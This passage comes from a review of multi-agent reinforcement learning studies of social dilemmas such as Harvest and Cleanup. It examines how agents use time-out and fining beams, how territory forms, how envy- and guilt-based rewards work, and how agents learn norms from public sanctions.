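The phase called maturity begins around episode 1,500. Shooting becomes more common and peace declines, but efficiency and sustainability recover and eventually rise slightly above their levels before the collapse.

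### How time-outs save apples

Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to a smaller effective population. Each hit removes one agent for 25 steps, so 200 hits in an episode, or one every five steps, would keep five of the twelve agents off the map on average. The other seven can harvest at full speed with less risk of stripping a patch.

The researchers also trained agents without the beam. Those agents often exhausted the orchard before the end of an episode, and their final sustainability was considerably lower. In other experiments, disabling a beam has had the opposite effect. The comparison is good evidence that the beam helped to preserve the apples in this game, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from having fewer harvesters. Agents also eat less while they aim, and they can use the beam to guard a place. A cleaner test would be to remove agents at random, as often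 as hits removed them, and see whether the orchard survived equally well.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) come close to such a test in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, where they added self-interested learners one at a time to a later version of Harvest. A single agent collected more apples than any larger group did in total. Groups of two to four kept the orchard productive in all five training runs, but the orchard collapsed with five to seven agents.

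Their result supports the idea that fewer harvesters can save the stock, but a small group differs from a large one with some members temporarily absent. In a group of four, each agent bears about a quarter of the future loss from overharvesting, which gives it some reason to hold back. An agent that shoots eight of its eleven rivals also leaves four agents in the orchard, but the eight return 25 steps later. Time-outs therefore reduce harvesting but do little to strengthen the shooter's own reason to conserve apples.

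### Who gains from a hit?

A shot can benefit the group even when the shooter loses more than it gains. Suppose each of twelve agents eats 0.1 apples per step. Removing one for 25 steps leaves the 2.5 apples it would have eaten to the other eleven. The shooter alone loses 0.5 apples, because it spends five steps aiming instead of eating.

| | Open map | Closed territory |
|---|---|---|
| Freed apples the shooter gets | 0.23 (one eleventh) | 2.5 (all) |
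| Apples lost while aiming | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Net gain to the shooter | −0.27 | 2.0 |

On the open map, the eleven remaining agents share the freed apples equally, so the shooter has a net loss. It breaks even when five agents, including itself, compete for the apples, and gains when fewer do.

Every agent also gains from regrowth, including the victim once it returns. If the hit leads to 2.4 extra apples later in the episode, each of the twelve agents gets 0.2. Even with this share, the shooter on the open map is 0.07 apples worse off, while each bystander is 0.43 better off. These figures are generous, because a freed apple that somebody eats at once cannot help its neighbours regrow. With these numbers, protecting the orchard by force is itself a public good, and every agent would do best to leave the shooting to another.

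Yet agents on the real open map did learn to shoot, probably because they don't share freed apples equally across the map. A shooter standing beside its victim can often reach the apples first, so it competes with perhaps one or two neighbours instead of ten. As in Gathering, an agent also gives up few apples by aiming when food is scarce.

Perolat and colleagues measured the incentives by mixing agents that had learned to use the beam with agents that had not. After 3,000 episodes of training, the shooters earned more than the non-shooters in every mixture. Every agent therefore did better by shooting, and in the resulting equilibrium all twelve were shooters. Average return, however, was highest with five shooters and seven non-shooters, so some shooting helped the group, but self-interest led to far more shooters than was best for it.

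The shooters' effect on the others also changed during training. After 500 episodes, replacing a shooter with a non-shooter lowered the returns of both types. After 3,000 episodes, when more than five agents were non-shooters, the same replacement raised the remaining shooters' returns and lowered the non-shooters'. This is plausibly because each remaining shooter faced fewer attacks, while the non-shooters shared their part of the orchard with another harvester.

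### Territory and inequality

Perolat and colleagues found a closed territory like the one in the calculation when they ran an experiment in which only one of the twelve agents could fire. That agent learned to drive the others out of one part of the map and keep the apples there for itself. It moved less than the others, ate more, and generally kept a healthy stock of apples in its territory.

The other eleven agents stripped the rest of the orchard, which was most of the map, so the attacks protected only the part that the shooter had stopped sharing. A researcher who measured only the guarded patch would miss the collapse around it. In the main experiment, by contrast, all twelve agents could shoot, and the resource recovered, with apples surviving across the map.

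Next, the researchers gave all twelve agents the beam again and used walls to vary how easily an agent could keep others out. Three of the maps had identical apples. One enclosed them in regions with a single entrance, another added two more entrances to each region, and the third had no interior walls. Outcomes were more unequal where agents could keep others out more easily. On the map with single entrances, the agent that did best early in training pulled far ahead, but its advantage eventually faded. On the other two maps, early success brought no lasting advantage.

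A fourth map also had regions with single entrances, but apples in one region grew closer together and so came back faster. On this map, the other agents never caught up with the early leader. All the agents started with the same abilities, so the lasting gap came from which agent learned to guard the rich region first. The gap faded when the regions were equally productive, so walls alone did not make it permanent.

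### Cooperation, property or coercion?

"Cooperation" is a poor description of what these agents learned. Agents in Gathering also shot each other, although they had nothing to conserve, so getting a larger share of the food by shooting rivals is enough to explain the behaviour. The benefit to the group in Harvest may have added to the shooters' reward, but there is no evidence in the experiments that they would have stopped shooting without it.

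A territory holder is more plausibly conserving the resource. Each intruder it removes leaves apples that will produce more apples, and the holder will probably eat those too. Its reward therefore depends on saving the stock, but agents outside the territory get nothing from it.

The average return fell when the number of shooters went from five to none, and also when it went from five to twelve. Researchers therefore also can't simply call the shooters defectors and the others cooperators, or the reverse, because replacing a defector with a cooperator should help the group.

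Perolat and colleagues favour an explanation from the economics of property. An owner who can keep others out has a reason to avoid overharvesting, because all the harm from it falls on the owner. They point to lobster fisheries in which fishers hold territories, and to laboratory experiments in which people divided a similar orchard among themselves. An invented example shows the appeal of this view. Suppose a patch starts with 60 apples. If twelve agents strip it, each gets 5. If one agent guards it and harvests carefully, the patch yields 300. The other eleven lose 55 apples between them, while the owner gains 295. The owner could replace all 55 and still have 245 left.

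The game gives the owner no way to repay anyone, though, and the coercion reading is strongest on this point. The excluded agents lose apples and playing time under an arrangement they never accepted and cannot appeal against. In the run with one shooter, they couldn't fight back, because the experimenters had armed only their rival. The human players in the laboratory divided the orchard into several territories, whereas here one agent had a territory and eleven had none. Property normally also involves other people recognising a claim, and nothing in the experiment shows that the agents recognised anything beyond the danger of being shot.

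Willis and colleagues also trained seven agents to share all their rewards equally. They found that even these agents would all have earned more if one had harvested alone while the other six stood idle in an empty corner. This would exclude agents even more completely than the territory experiment did, but the idle agents would receive an equal share of the apples. Keeping most agents away from a fragile resource can therefore benefit all of them. The stronger objection to the armed territory is that its owner keeps all the apples and holds the territory by force.

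### Do later versions show the same pattern?

Later experiments give more support to the defence of enclosed territory than to the recovery on an open map. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) trained agents on three versions of Harvest: one open, one with rooms that a single agent could defend, and one with rooms whose two entrances took two agents to defend. They used three learning algorithms and trained each agent for a billion steps, either on its own reward or on a reward shared by the whole group. The table gives average apples per agent, with ranges across the algorithms.

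| Map | Random actions | Own reward | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 30 | 16 | 51–66 |
| Rooms one agent can defend | 0.3 | 51–99 | 17–28 |
| Rooms two agents must defend | 0.2 | 19–21 | 20–45 |

On the open map, self-interested agents ended up with about half as many apples as agents acting at random. They never recovered, whereas Perolat and colleagues' agents did about as badly at their lowest point but later improved. In rooms that one agent could defend, self-interested agents did much better and outperformed agents with a shared reward. Part of that advantage may arise because agents that share a reward have trouble learning which of their own actions helped.

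The rooms with two entrances were harder because an agent had to rely on a partner to guard the other entrance and not eat too much. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues already knew that agents rarely learned to do this. To produce reliable partners for their tests, they penalised some agents during training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. Each of those agents then treated its half as private territory.

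The 2021 paper has three authors in common with the 2017 one, yet it cites the earlier work as evidence that self-interested agents on open maps cause a tragedy. It does not mention the later recovery there. One possible reason for the different outcomes is that apples in the newer game grow back much more slowly:

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step, 2017 | Chance of regrowth per step, Melting Pot |
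|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 or more | 10% | 2.5% |

When one apple is left nearby, an empty spot takes an average of 100 steps to refill in the original version and 1,000 steps, an entire episode, in the newer one. If agents start shooting only once apples are scarce, they may be too late to save a slow-growing patch. But the newer open map also had sixteen agents instead of twelve, and the learning algorithms were different, so one cannot tell from this comparison which change mattered.

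In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the three maps for seven agents, with the slower regrowth. Their self-interested agents failed on all three, scoring 67 on the open map, 71 in the rooms with one entrance and 69 in those with two. Agents with a shared reward scored 420, 338 and 342 respectively. The self-interested agents left fewer than two apples on average, so the walls had not led them to protect the stock.

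The failure in the rooms with one entrance conflicts with the Melting Pot result, and the reason isn't clear. The agents may never have learned to guard a door. Guo, Shi and colleagues did not report how often agents fired, so this can't be ruled out. In the main runs, all agents shared one neural network, which might have prevented any single agent from becoming a guard, but separate networks gave essentially the same learning curves.

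Walls did help when agents had some stake in one another's success. When Guo, Shi and colleagues made another agent's apple worth a quarter as much to each agent as its own, the agents scored 191 in the rooms with one entrance but only 70 on the open map. Walls can protect apples even if nobody shoots. In another test, a single greedy agent could do severe damage on the open map. It took more than one in the rooms with one entrance, because an agent that had emptied one room still had to find its way into the other.

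Agents could also use the beam to protect an open orchard by firing at those doing the damage. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues tested this by placing fourteen trained agents with two greedy outsiders that often fired their beams. The intended solution was to harvest carefully and shoot the outsiders whenever they approached a patch. Agents trained on a shared reward had learned to harvest with restraint but not to defend the orchard against outsiders. They earned 51 to 66 apples each among themselves, but only 16 to 25 with the outsiders present.

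Agents could also reduce the number harvesting at once by taking turns, which would spread the waiting evenly and require no shooting. *Melting Pot 2.0* reports no observed cases of agents learning this spontaneously in the rooms with one entrance. It describes exclusion as the best known solution there, while acknowledging the inequality it causes. The benchmark wouldn't reward turn-taking for being fairer, because it scores the average return and ignores how agents divide it.

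A small change to what agents observe may make turn-taking easier to learn. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (2021) describes agents that all see the same arbitrary signal and learn conventions about when to harvest, without communicating or receiving extra rewards. A different learning rule can also help. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that its agents far outscored the standard methods on the open map, even with two exploitative agents in the group of seven. The researchers tested the best of ten training runs, so the result doesn't show what these agents usually learn.

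## When do agents use the same beam to punish free riders?

Agents in Harvest had a selfish reason to shoot, because a rival in a time-out leaves more apples for the shooter. Punishing a free rider usually brings no such direct gain. The punisher gives something up so that the target will behave differently later, and the whole group shares any improvement. Hughes and colleagues studied this in Cleanup, where apples grow only if somebody clears waste from the water. They gave agents a beam that fines its target.

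### Two beams in Cleanup

Five agents share an orchard and a river. Waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 at each step until it covers 40% of the water. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up. Each episode starts with waste just above the level at which growth stops, so no agent can eat until one of them cleans the river. The river is away from the orchard, so an agent that cleans has to leave the apples to the others. An agent gets 1 point for each apple it eats and none for cleaning.

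Agents use separate commands to fire a cleaning beam and a fining beam, so no single shot can both clear waste and hurt another agent. A hit from the fining beam takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target, while a miss takes none. Only the fining beam is dual-use, because an agent can fire it at an idle agent or a working one, and the target loses 50 points either way.

*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) found that a person playing Cleanup earned more by free riding than by cleaning when the other four players all cleaned. Hughes and colleagues had found the same for their learning agents.

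### The second-order free-rider problem

Suppose one fine persuades an idler to clean, and all five agents share the resulting apples equally. With Cleanup's real fine and invented numbers of extra apples, the changes in score are:

| Extra apples | Shooter | Each of three bystanders | Target | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.2 | +0.8 | −49.2 | −47 |
| 10 | +1 | +2 | −48 | −41 |
| 100 | +19 | +20 | −30 | +49 |

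In every row, a bystander finishes 1 point ahead of the shooter, so each agent would prefer someone else to fire, as on the open map in Harvest. This is the second-order free-rider problem, in which agents leave the punishing to others just as they leave the cleaning to others in the first-order problem. *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (2014) describes the means of punishment as itself a public good. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021) works through a case with agents that don't contribute, agents that only contribute, and agents that contribute and also give up some of their payoff to punish. Those that only contribute always earn more than those that also punish.

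The benefit also comes late. At a discount factor of 0.99, apples that arrive 200 steps after the shot count for about 13% of their undiscounted value. In the middle row, this reduces the shooter's share of the apples from 2 points to 0.27, so firing leaves it 0.73 points worse off overall.

For independent learners, the delay between a shot and its benefit can be much longer. An agent that learns from fines may need many episodes to change its policy, but the shooter's estimates include only rewards from the current episode. A shot could therefore help turn a neighbour into a reliable cleaner without the shooter ever linking the extra apples to that shot.

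In the middle row, without discounting, the shooter gains 1 point while the group loses 41. Agents can therefore punish too much, as well as too little, when a fine takes few points from the shooter and many from the target.

*The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) describes laboratory experiments by the economists Fehr and Gächter in which people paid to punish free riders. In repeated games, the option to punish raised average cooperation. Selfish reward doesn't easily explain why people pay to punish, so Hughes and colleagues gave their agents a different kind of reward.

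### A reward with envy and guilt

Their model comes from the economists Fehr and Schmidt, who proposed that some people dislike inequality in both directions. Being behind others bothers them, which Hughes and colleagues loosely call envy, and so does being ahead, which they call guilt. An agent i in a group of N learns from a subjective reward:

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

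Here rᵢ is the agent's ordinary reward and the sums run over all the other agents j. The envy weight α multiplies the average amount by which others are ahead, and the guilt weight β multiplies the average amount by which they are behind. (This α has nothing to do with the learning rate.)

The comparison uses smoothed rewards, e, because agents rarely eat at the same moment. At each step, an agent's trace shrinks by a factor γλ and then grows by its latest reward:

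eⱼ ← γλeⱼ + rⱼ

Each agent's trace is a sum of its past rewards in which older rewards count less. If γλ is 0.9, the trace of an agent that eats 0.2 apples per step settles at about 2. Every agent can see every other agent's trace as well as its own.

Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05, which make the penalty for being behind a hundred times the penalty for being ahead by the same amount. The table shows one step with these weights, five agents and an invented γλ of 0.9. Agent A has been cleaning, and agent D has just eaten an apple.

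| Agent | Old trace | Reward now | New trace | Envy | Guilt | Subjective reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 0 | −12.5 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 0.02 | −3.52 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 0.02 | −3.52 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.06 | −0.06 |
| E | 4 | 0 | 3.6 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

Only E is ahead of D, by 0.8, so D's envy is 5/4 × 0.8 = 1. D leads A by 2.8 and B and C by 1 each, so its guilt is 0.05/4 × 4.8 = 0.06. Together they total 1.06, slightly more than the reward for the apple.

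If A now fines E, the 50 points come off both E's score and its trace, and E drops from first place to last. A no longer envies E, which raises A's subjective reward by 4.5 points per step. A is slightly worse off on the step when it fires, because it loses 1 point for the shot and its trace falls further below those of B, C and D. It is better off from the next step on. If everyone's income otherwise stays steady, E takes about 25 steps to overtake A again, and by then A has gained about 70 points of subjective reward, even if E never starts cleaning and no extra apples grow.

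Envy overcomes both obstacles to punishment because the shooter receives a benefit that bystanders can't fully share and that begins on the step after the shot.

### Guilt works in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues tested guilt and envy separately in both games. Ordinary selfish agents did badly in each.

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Large improvement | Small improvement |
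| Envy | No improvement in cooperation | Large improvement, even with one envious agent in five |

In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents settled into having two members do large amounts of cleaning, without relying on the fining beam. In Harvest, a single envious agent could fine the others often enough to keep the orchard productive.

Cooperating means leaving apples alone in Harvest and cleaning the river in Cleanup. In Harvest, an agent that gets fined while eating can avoid the next fine by moving away, which helps preserve the apples whatever its reason for leaving. In Cleanup, an agent that flees the orchard still has to discover cleaning, and being fined doesn't teach it to clean. Envy may even discourage cleaning, since in the worked example the agent that cleaned has by far the worst subjective reward.

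Guilt is a better guide in Cleanup than in Harvest. A guilty agent feels better when others catch up, and in Cleanup it can help them by cleaning, which grows apples for them to eat. In Harvest, whether taking an apple does harm depends on the apples around it, and their arrangement changes quickly, so guilt is only a noisy signal of when to hold back.

Hughes and colleagues also offer a small model of why guilt works only when enough others cooperate. In the short run, a free rider gets d and a cooperator gets a smaller amount c. If a share s of a large group cooperates, the average payoff is d − (d − c)s. Suppose guilt lowers a free rider's payoff by w times its lead over the average. The free rider then gets d − w(d − c)s, so cooperating is better when ws is greater than 1. With w = 2, that happens when more than half the group cooperates. (The weight w is not β itself, because the traces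 add up many steps of income.) The model fits their finding that guilt worked only when a large part of the group had it, while a few guilty agents in a selfish group end up doing the work for the selfish ones.

Delaying the guilt signal in Cleanup or the envy signal in Harvest eliminated the benefit. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2020) reports a related advantage of prompt punishment. Agents learn more easily to avoid poisonous berries, whose ill effects come much later, when other agents punish them for eating the berries.

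Envy in Harvest was also wasteful. The group ate more apples than selfish agents did but lost much of that gain to fines, because each hit destroys 51 points, the value of 51 apples.

### Is the envious agent punishing anyone?

Hughes and colleagues describe the envious agent in Harvest as punishing defectors, but they measured how much agents ate, when they ate it and how equally they shared it, not who got hit. They argue that defectors are likely targets, partly because agents may avoid hitting others that punish, for fear of retaliation. This is plausible, but the results don't depend on it. An agent that fined whoever was eating most would also drive others away from the apples and relieve pressure on the orchard, much as time-outs did in the earlier version of the game.

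The formula points towards that simpler account, because it compares incomes and contains no term for cleaning, overharvesting or any other conduct. In many games the agent with the highest income will be a free rider, but it could also be a careful harvester with a good patch.

To separate envy from the punishment of free riding, Hughes and colleagues ran a small experiment with two agents in separate rooms. The left agent got twice as many apples as the right agent, which could press a button to remove every apple the left agent had not yet collected. Pressing the button earned the right agent no apples, and the left agent had done nothing except start out richer. Selfish agents didn't press the button, but envious agents did.

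A similar problem appears in larger groups. *Fairness over Equality* trained ten agents in a version of Harvest with a time-out beam, where apples were worth 1.5 points to half the agents and 0.5 to the rest. In one setup, the agents used social value orientation, a different rule that penalises an agent when its reward and the others' average are out of balance. Both halves of the group fired equally often, but the high earners spent more time off the map. The researchers conclude that low earners were targeting them, because knocking out a high earner narrows the gap in rewards even if that agent has harvested responsibly. The evidence is indirect, but the difference in time off the map disappeared when the researchers changed the reward in several ways, including measuring each agent's income against its own usual range.

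With the envy-and-guilt formula, the low earners in the same game instead stopped moving and left the apples to the high earners.

The most recent test produced both shooting and paralysis. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, retrained inequity-averse agents with a newer learning algorithm. In Cleanup, five of these agents scored 964 points in total, compared with 248 for selfish agents. In Harvest, where each group had seven agents, the selfish group scored 211 and the inequity-averse group averaged −1,935. Collecting apples can't produce a negative total, so the loss must have come from the beam.

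That average probably reflects one group that fought constantly and seven that hardly harvested. The average and its 95% interval, which extends 4,576 points in each direction over eight training runs, are almost exactly what one would get if a single run lost about 15,500 points, or some 300 hits per episode, and the other seven ended near zero. Mohamed and colleagues write that the agents almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another.

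The result suggests that the earlier success in Harvest is fragile, but doesn't refute it, because that success came from a different algorithm and smaller groups, some with only one envious member. *Role Play* (2024) hints at similar trouble in Cleanup. It disabled the attack action for selfish and inequity-averse agents because they otherwise became unresponsive after training.

Guilt can also be misplaced. An agent that is busy cleaning has a low trace even though apples will soon grow for it, so an agent eating beside it appears far ahead. Mohamed and colleagues found that a strong guilt weight made agents stop eating. To correct this, they judged each agent partly by the reward it could expect next. This change, combined with a method for estimating other agents' rewards instead of reading them directly, raised the Cleanup score from 964 to 1,353, and the five agents shared both the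 apples and the cleaning fairly evenly.

### Paying agents to punish

Agents could learn to punish free riders without envy if punishing increased their own reward. *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* (Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, 2021) tested this with ordinary selfish Q-learners. At each step, the agents meet in random pairs, and each one chooses whether to cooperate or defect and names an action to penalise. If its partner has taken that action, the partner pays it a fine.

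In a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, fines produced full cooperation after about 500 steps. Schmid and colleagues then used a public goods game with 32, 64 or 128 agents. More than 90% of the agents cooperated when there were fines, but cooperation collapsed without them. Each fine is a transfer, so no points are lost.

Agents also use the same command to rob partners that have done nothing wrong. In a group of 64 agents with a fine of 160 points, about 50 ended up cooperating and penalising defection. About 14 penalised cooperation instead. Of these, about ten cooperated themselves and about four defected.

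Surprisingly few agents penalised cooperation, even though the majority could have earned far more by doing so. With about 60 cooperators in the group, an agent that penalises defection meets a defector roughly once in 16 steps and collects about 10 points a step on average, while one that penalises cooperation would collect about 150.

The agents may have explored too little late in training to discover that the profitable target had changed. They learned to penalise defection early, while defectors were common, then took fewer and fewer random actions, and almost none by the end. Schmid and colleagues suggest something similar for the two-player game, where their own analysis found no stable equilibrium. High cooperation after 4,000 steps is thus weak evidence that it would last if the agents kept exploring.

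Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, avoided the robbery problem by rewarding punishment only when its target had defected. Five agents repeatedly played the Prisoner's Dilemma and could then punish each other. In direct punishment, an agent punishes its own partner, while in third-party punishment, it punishes an agent for what that agent did to someone else.

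The punisher lost 10 points and the target lost 3. If the target had defected, the punisher got either 7 or 12 points back, depending on the version, so it lost 3 overall or gained 2. When punishers lost 3, agents did not learn to punish and no population settled into cooperation. Public reputations and partner choice, which researchers often propose as solutions to the second-order problem, did not change this. When punishers gained 2, every population learned to cooperate.

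Under direct punishment, agents at first punished cooperators and defectors alike, and defection stayed common for about 350 episodes. They then learned to punish only defectors, and punishment became rare as cooperation spread. Third-party punishment produced more cooperation, and sooner, but agents never entirely stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suspect that cooperation spread so fast that agents saw too few defectors to learn whom they would benefit from punishing.

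Populations that used both forms of punishment cooperated most but earned the least reward, because agents had two opportunities to punish in every interaction and mistakes greatly reduced their reward. Cooperation and welfare therefore don't always rise together, as was also the case with the envious agents in Harvest.

The bounty works because the simulation itself tracks who has defected. This is simple in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is a single action. In Cleanup, a designer would first have to decide whether an agent standing in the orchard is free riding or is between turns cleaning the river.

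A bonus that depends on the agents' own judgement can fail badly. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) used the Coin Game to test an existing method that rewards agents for punishing in line with a group consensus. In this game, an agent that takes a coin of its partner's colour gains 1 point and the partner loses 2. Both agents ended up punishing every action to get the bonus, and neither learned to collect coins.

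### Punishing by rule

Some researchers don't let agents decide whether to punish. In Yaman and colleagues' model, a table fixes how much an agent in one role rewards or fines an agent in another, and every agent must apply it. An evolutionary search then looks for tables that raise the group's average payoff. This method can be used to study which sanctions would help a group, but it assumes that agents will impose them and doesn't explain why they would. Yaman and colleagues acknowledge this and appeal to a metanorm, a rule that requires people to enforce the other rules.

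Tang and colleagues use a more flexible rule. They train a network to predict which of another agent's actions would hurt the observer's reward most. An action counts as defection if the network gives it a probability above an equal share, which is 20% when there are five possible actions. The observer then reduces the other agent's reward in proportion to that probability and loses a similar amount itself. It punishes less often if past punishments have not reduced defections.

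The rule changes the incentives in a public goods game where five players can each contribute 1 point, which the game triples and divides equally. A contributor gets back only 0.6 points from its own contribution, so it loses 0.4. Contributing becomes the better choice if each of the other four players fines a non-contributor more than 0.1 points. The cost of punishing doesn't affect this choice, because the rule makes players bear it whether or not they contribute. In simulations, full cooperation required larger fines, of 0.2 or 0.3 points depending on the cost of punishing.

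The rule also worked in four grid games, including the Coin Game, where ordinary selfish learners with a punishing action kept taking each other's coins. Most of the benefit came from choosing the right targets. Agents with a trained network scored about 24.6 points in the Coin Game, compared with 0.01 for agents with an untrained one. Punishing less when punishment failed made almost no difference among agents that responded to fines, but agents that did so lost less against partners that always defected.

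"Defection" in this scheme means any action that hurts the observer. In the Coin Game, such actions also hurt the group, because when a player takes a partner's coin, the partner loses more than the taker gains. In an orchard, harm to the observer and harm to the group could easily differ. A neighbour that picks the nearest ripe apple from a dense patch does the stock little harm but still takes an apple the observer wanted.

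## Can agents learn whom the group accepts as a target?

Tang and colleagues' agents each punish whatever hurts them, so two agents that see the same act can disagree about whether it deserves a hit. A social norm could settle the disagreement. In this literature, a norm is a group's shared division of behaviour into approved and disapproved kinds, backed by sanctions. If agents learned such a division, an onlooker could tell much more from a shot, because a hit would enforce the norm only if its target had violated it.

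A norm can discourage free riding without any extra shooting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a group works, half free rides, and every agent is hit in 2.5% of its encounters. Working then offers no protection. If the total number of hits stays the same but free riders are hit in 4% of encounters and workers in 1%, a free rider that starts to work avoids three-quarters of the hits it would otherwise take.

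Shots at violators can also teach agents that were not hit. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) holds that a sanction works largely by showing everyone who sees or hears of it what is normative. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) separates a sanction's role as evidence that a norm exists from its role as a motive to comply. An agent that learns norms by watching shots will also see robbers' shots, which provide a motive to stay away from the food but are misleading evidence about any norm.

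### An agent that learns from everyone's shots

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) introduces an agent that learns this way. Whenever one agent has another in range of its beam, a public record stores what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and not firing counts as approval, whatever the agent's reason. Agents can read the whole record, but they cannot see one another's rewards, which the envious and guilty agents of Hughes and colleagues had to see.

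Each agent uses the record to train its own classifier, a neural network that takes in a single image and predicts whether the group would disapprove of the agent in view. Agents hold fire much more often than they shoot, so training gives the two classes equal total weight. The classifier therefore predicts disapproval for any kind of target that agents fire at more often than average. Suppose agents fire at 1% of all targets but at 3% of grey ones. With equal weights, the odds of disapproval for a grey target are (3/97) × (99/1), or about 3 to 1, so the classifier outputs about 0.75 even though agents hold fire on 97% of grey targets.

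The prediction determines an internal reward, which the agent receives on top of its ordinary one:

- +α if it hits a target and the classifier's output is at least 0.5
- −β if it hits a target and the output is below 0.5
- 0 if it doesn't fire

The agent's policy also receives the prediction as an input. In the main experiments, β was twice α. An agent loses nothing by leaving punishment to others, but it earns the bonus only by shooting. The designers thus gave every agent a motive to punish along with the group, which removes much of the second-order free-rider problem by assumption.

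A convention forms through a feedback loop, which Vinitsky and colleagues call a bandwagon effect. Early in training, some kinds of target are slightly more common than others by chance. The classifiers detect this pattern, and the bonus makes agents fire at those targets more often, which makes them still more common in the record. The classifiers soon became accurate, partly because agents changed their shooting to match the predictions. High accuracy therefore shows that the agents agreed on targets, but those targets may not have been sensible.

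The researchers stopped training the classifiers after 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game. When they continued training in one game, the group's reward rose sharply and then fell. They suggest two possible reasons. Once most agents work, stray shots land mainly on workers, so the classifiers may learn to recommend shooting workers. The classifiers may also forget how to treat an offence that no longer occurs.

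### One colour of berry, one kind of pollution

In the first test game, sixteen agents share a field with 384 sites for red, green or blue berries. An agent can replant a site in another colour. (An earlier version of the game had no beam.) Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half have the same preference for green. The chance that a berry grows on an empty site at each step is 0.0000025 times the number of sites of its colour, so berries grow fastest when the whole field is one colour. If agents ate every berry at once and shared each colour evenly, 1,000 steps would bring:

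| Field | Berries | Average points per berry | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 123 | 1.33 | 164 |
| All blue | 369 | 1 | 369 |
| All red or all green | 369 | 1.5 | 553 |

Agents have to agree on a colour, which is hard when half prefer red and half prefer green. They also have to plant, which takes time they could spend eating, so each would prefer to leave the planting to others.

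The second game is a variant of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution. Apples grow faster when the two amounts are more unequal, so cleaning both kinds equally achieves nothing. Agents must again choose a common project and share the work.

In both games, a first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and leaves a temporary mark on it. A second hit while the mark lasts removes the target for 25 steps and deducts 10 points from its score. The shooter loses only time, unless its choice of target conflicts with the classifier's output.

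Agents also change colour depending on what they have done recently. An agent that plants a red berry turns red, and one that eats may turn grey, so a grey agent is usually a free rider. These colours make classification far easier because a single image shows a target's recent behaviour.

Vinitsky and colleagues compared groups of these agents with groups that used the same learning algorithm without the internal reward, in 20 runs of the berry game and 10 of the cleaning game. The norm-learning groups earned more in both, even after the researchers subtracted the penalties for hits. In the berry game, the most common colour covered more than half the field on average, and in the cleaning game the agents favoured one kind of pollution.

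A bare majority of one colour would not increase berry growth much. If half the field is red and the rest is split evenly between green and blue, the growth formula gives 138 berries per 1,000 steps, only 12% more than with equal thirds. The large gains come from fields that are nearly all one colour, though individual runs varied widely.

The norm-learning agents fired the beam about as often as the baseline agents in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so Vinitsky and colleagues conclude that the improvement came from how the agents used the beam, not from firing it less. In the berry game, an agent's colour also became a better predictor of whether it would be hit. Grey agents, and agents that planted the second most common colour, were more likely to be hit than those that planted the dominant one.

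### Shots fired to compete for food

Vinitsky and colleagues stress that agents in both games also have reasons to shoot that are unrelated to norms, "especially to compete for berries/apples". The public record stores these shots as disapproval, just as it does shots at free riders. The researchers suggest that the classifiers may first have learned a pattern as simple as shooting an agent that might compete for a visible berry. A classifier that learned this pattern would give agents a bonus for shooting competitors to get berries.

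They compare the beam to a car horn, which drivers use both to scold and to warn. Drivers can usually tell which is meant from context, but the classifier could distinguish scolding from warning only if the two looked different in a single image.

The colour results support punishment as the explanation, but they don't rule out competition. A grey agent has recently eaten, so it is probably close to ripe berries, where a hungry neighbour has most to gain by freezing it. The difference between planters of two colours is better evidence, because both have recently worked. A better test would show a trained agent one grey and one coloured target, equally far from the same berry, and record which it shoots.

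The internal penalty can also be too small to deter agents from freezing approved neighbours to take their food. In the berry game, β was 0.4 and a berry was worth 1 or 2 points, so an agent would profit if freezing an approved neighbour gained it even one extra berry. In the cleaning game, β was 2 and an apple was worth 1, so an agent had to gain more than two extra apples to profit. When the researchers reduced both α and β to 0.9, less than the value of an apple, the group earned slightly less but still beat the baseline.

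Anagnou, Polani and Salge (2025), in *Normative Feeling*, propose a way to tell punishment from competition across whole populations. They define punishment as harm that an agent inflicts because its target has violated an explicit criterion, such as a limit on how much to eat. Under identical conditions, competition pushes every population towards the same outcome, whereas norms can differ. The berry game fits the description of a norm, since different runs settled on different colours. But this test applies to the convention, not to each shot, and a group that settled arbitrarily on a colour whose planters everybody robs would also pass it.

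### How a pointless rule improves enforcement

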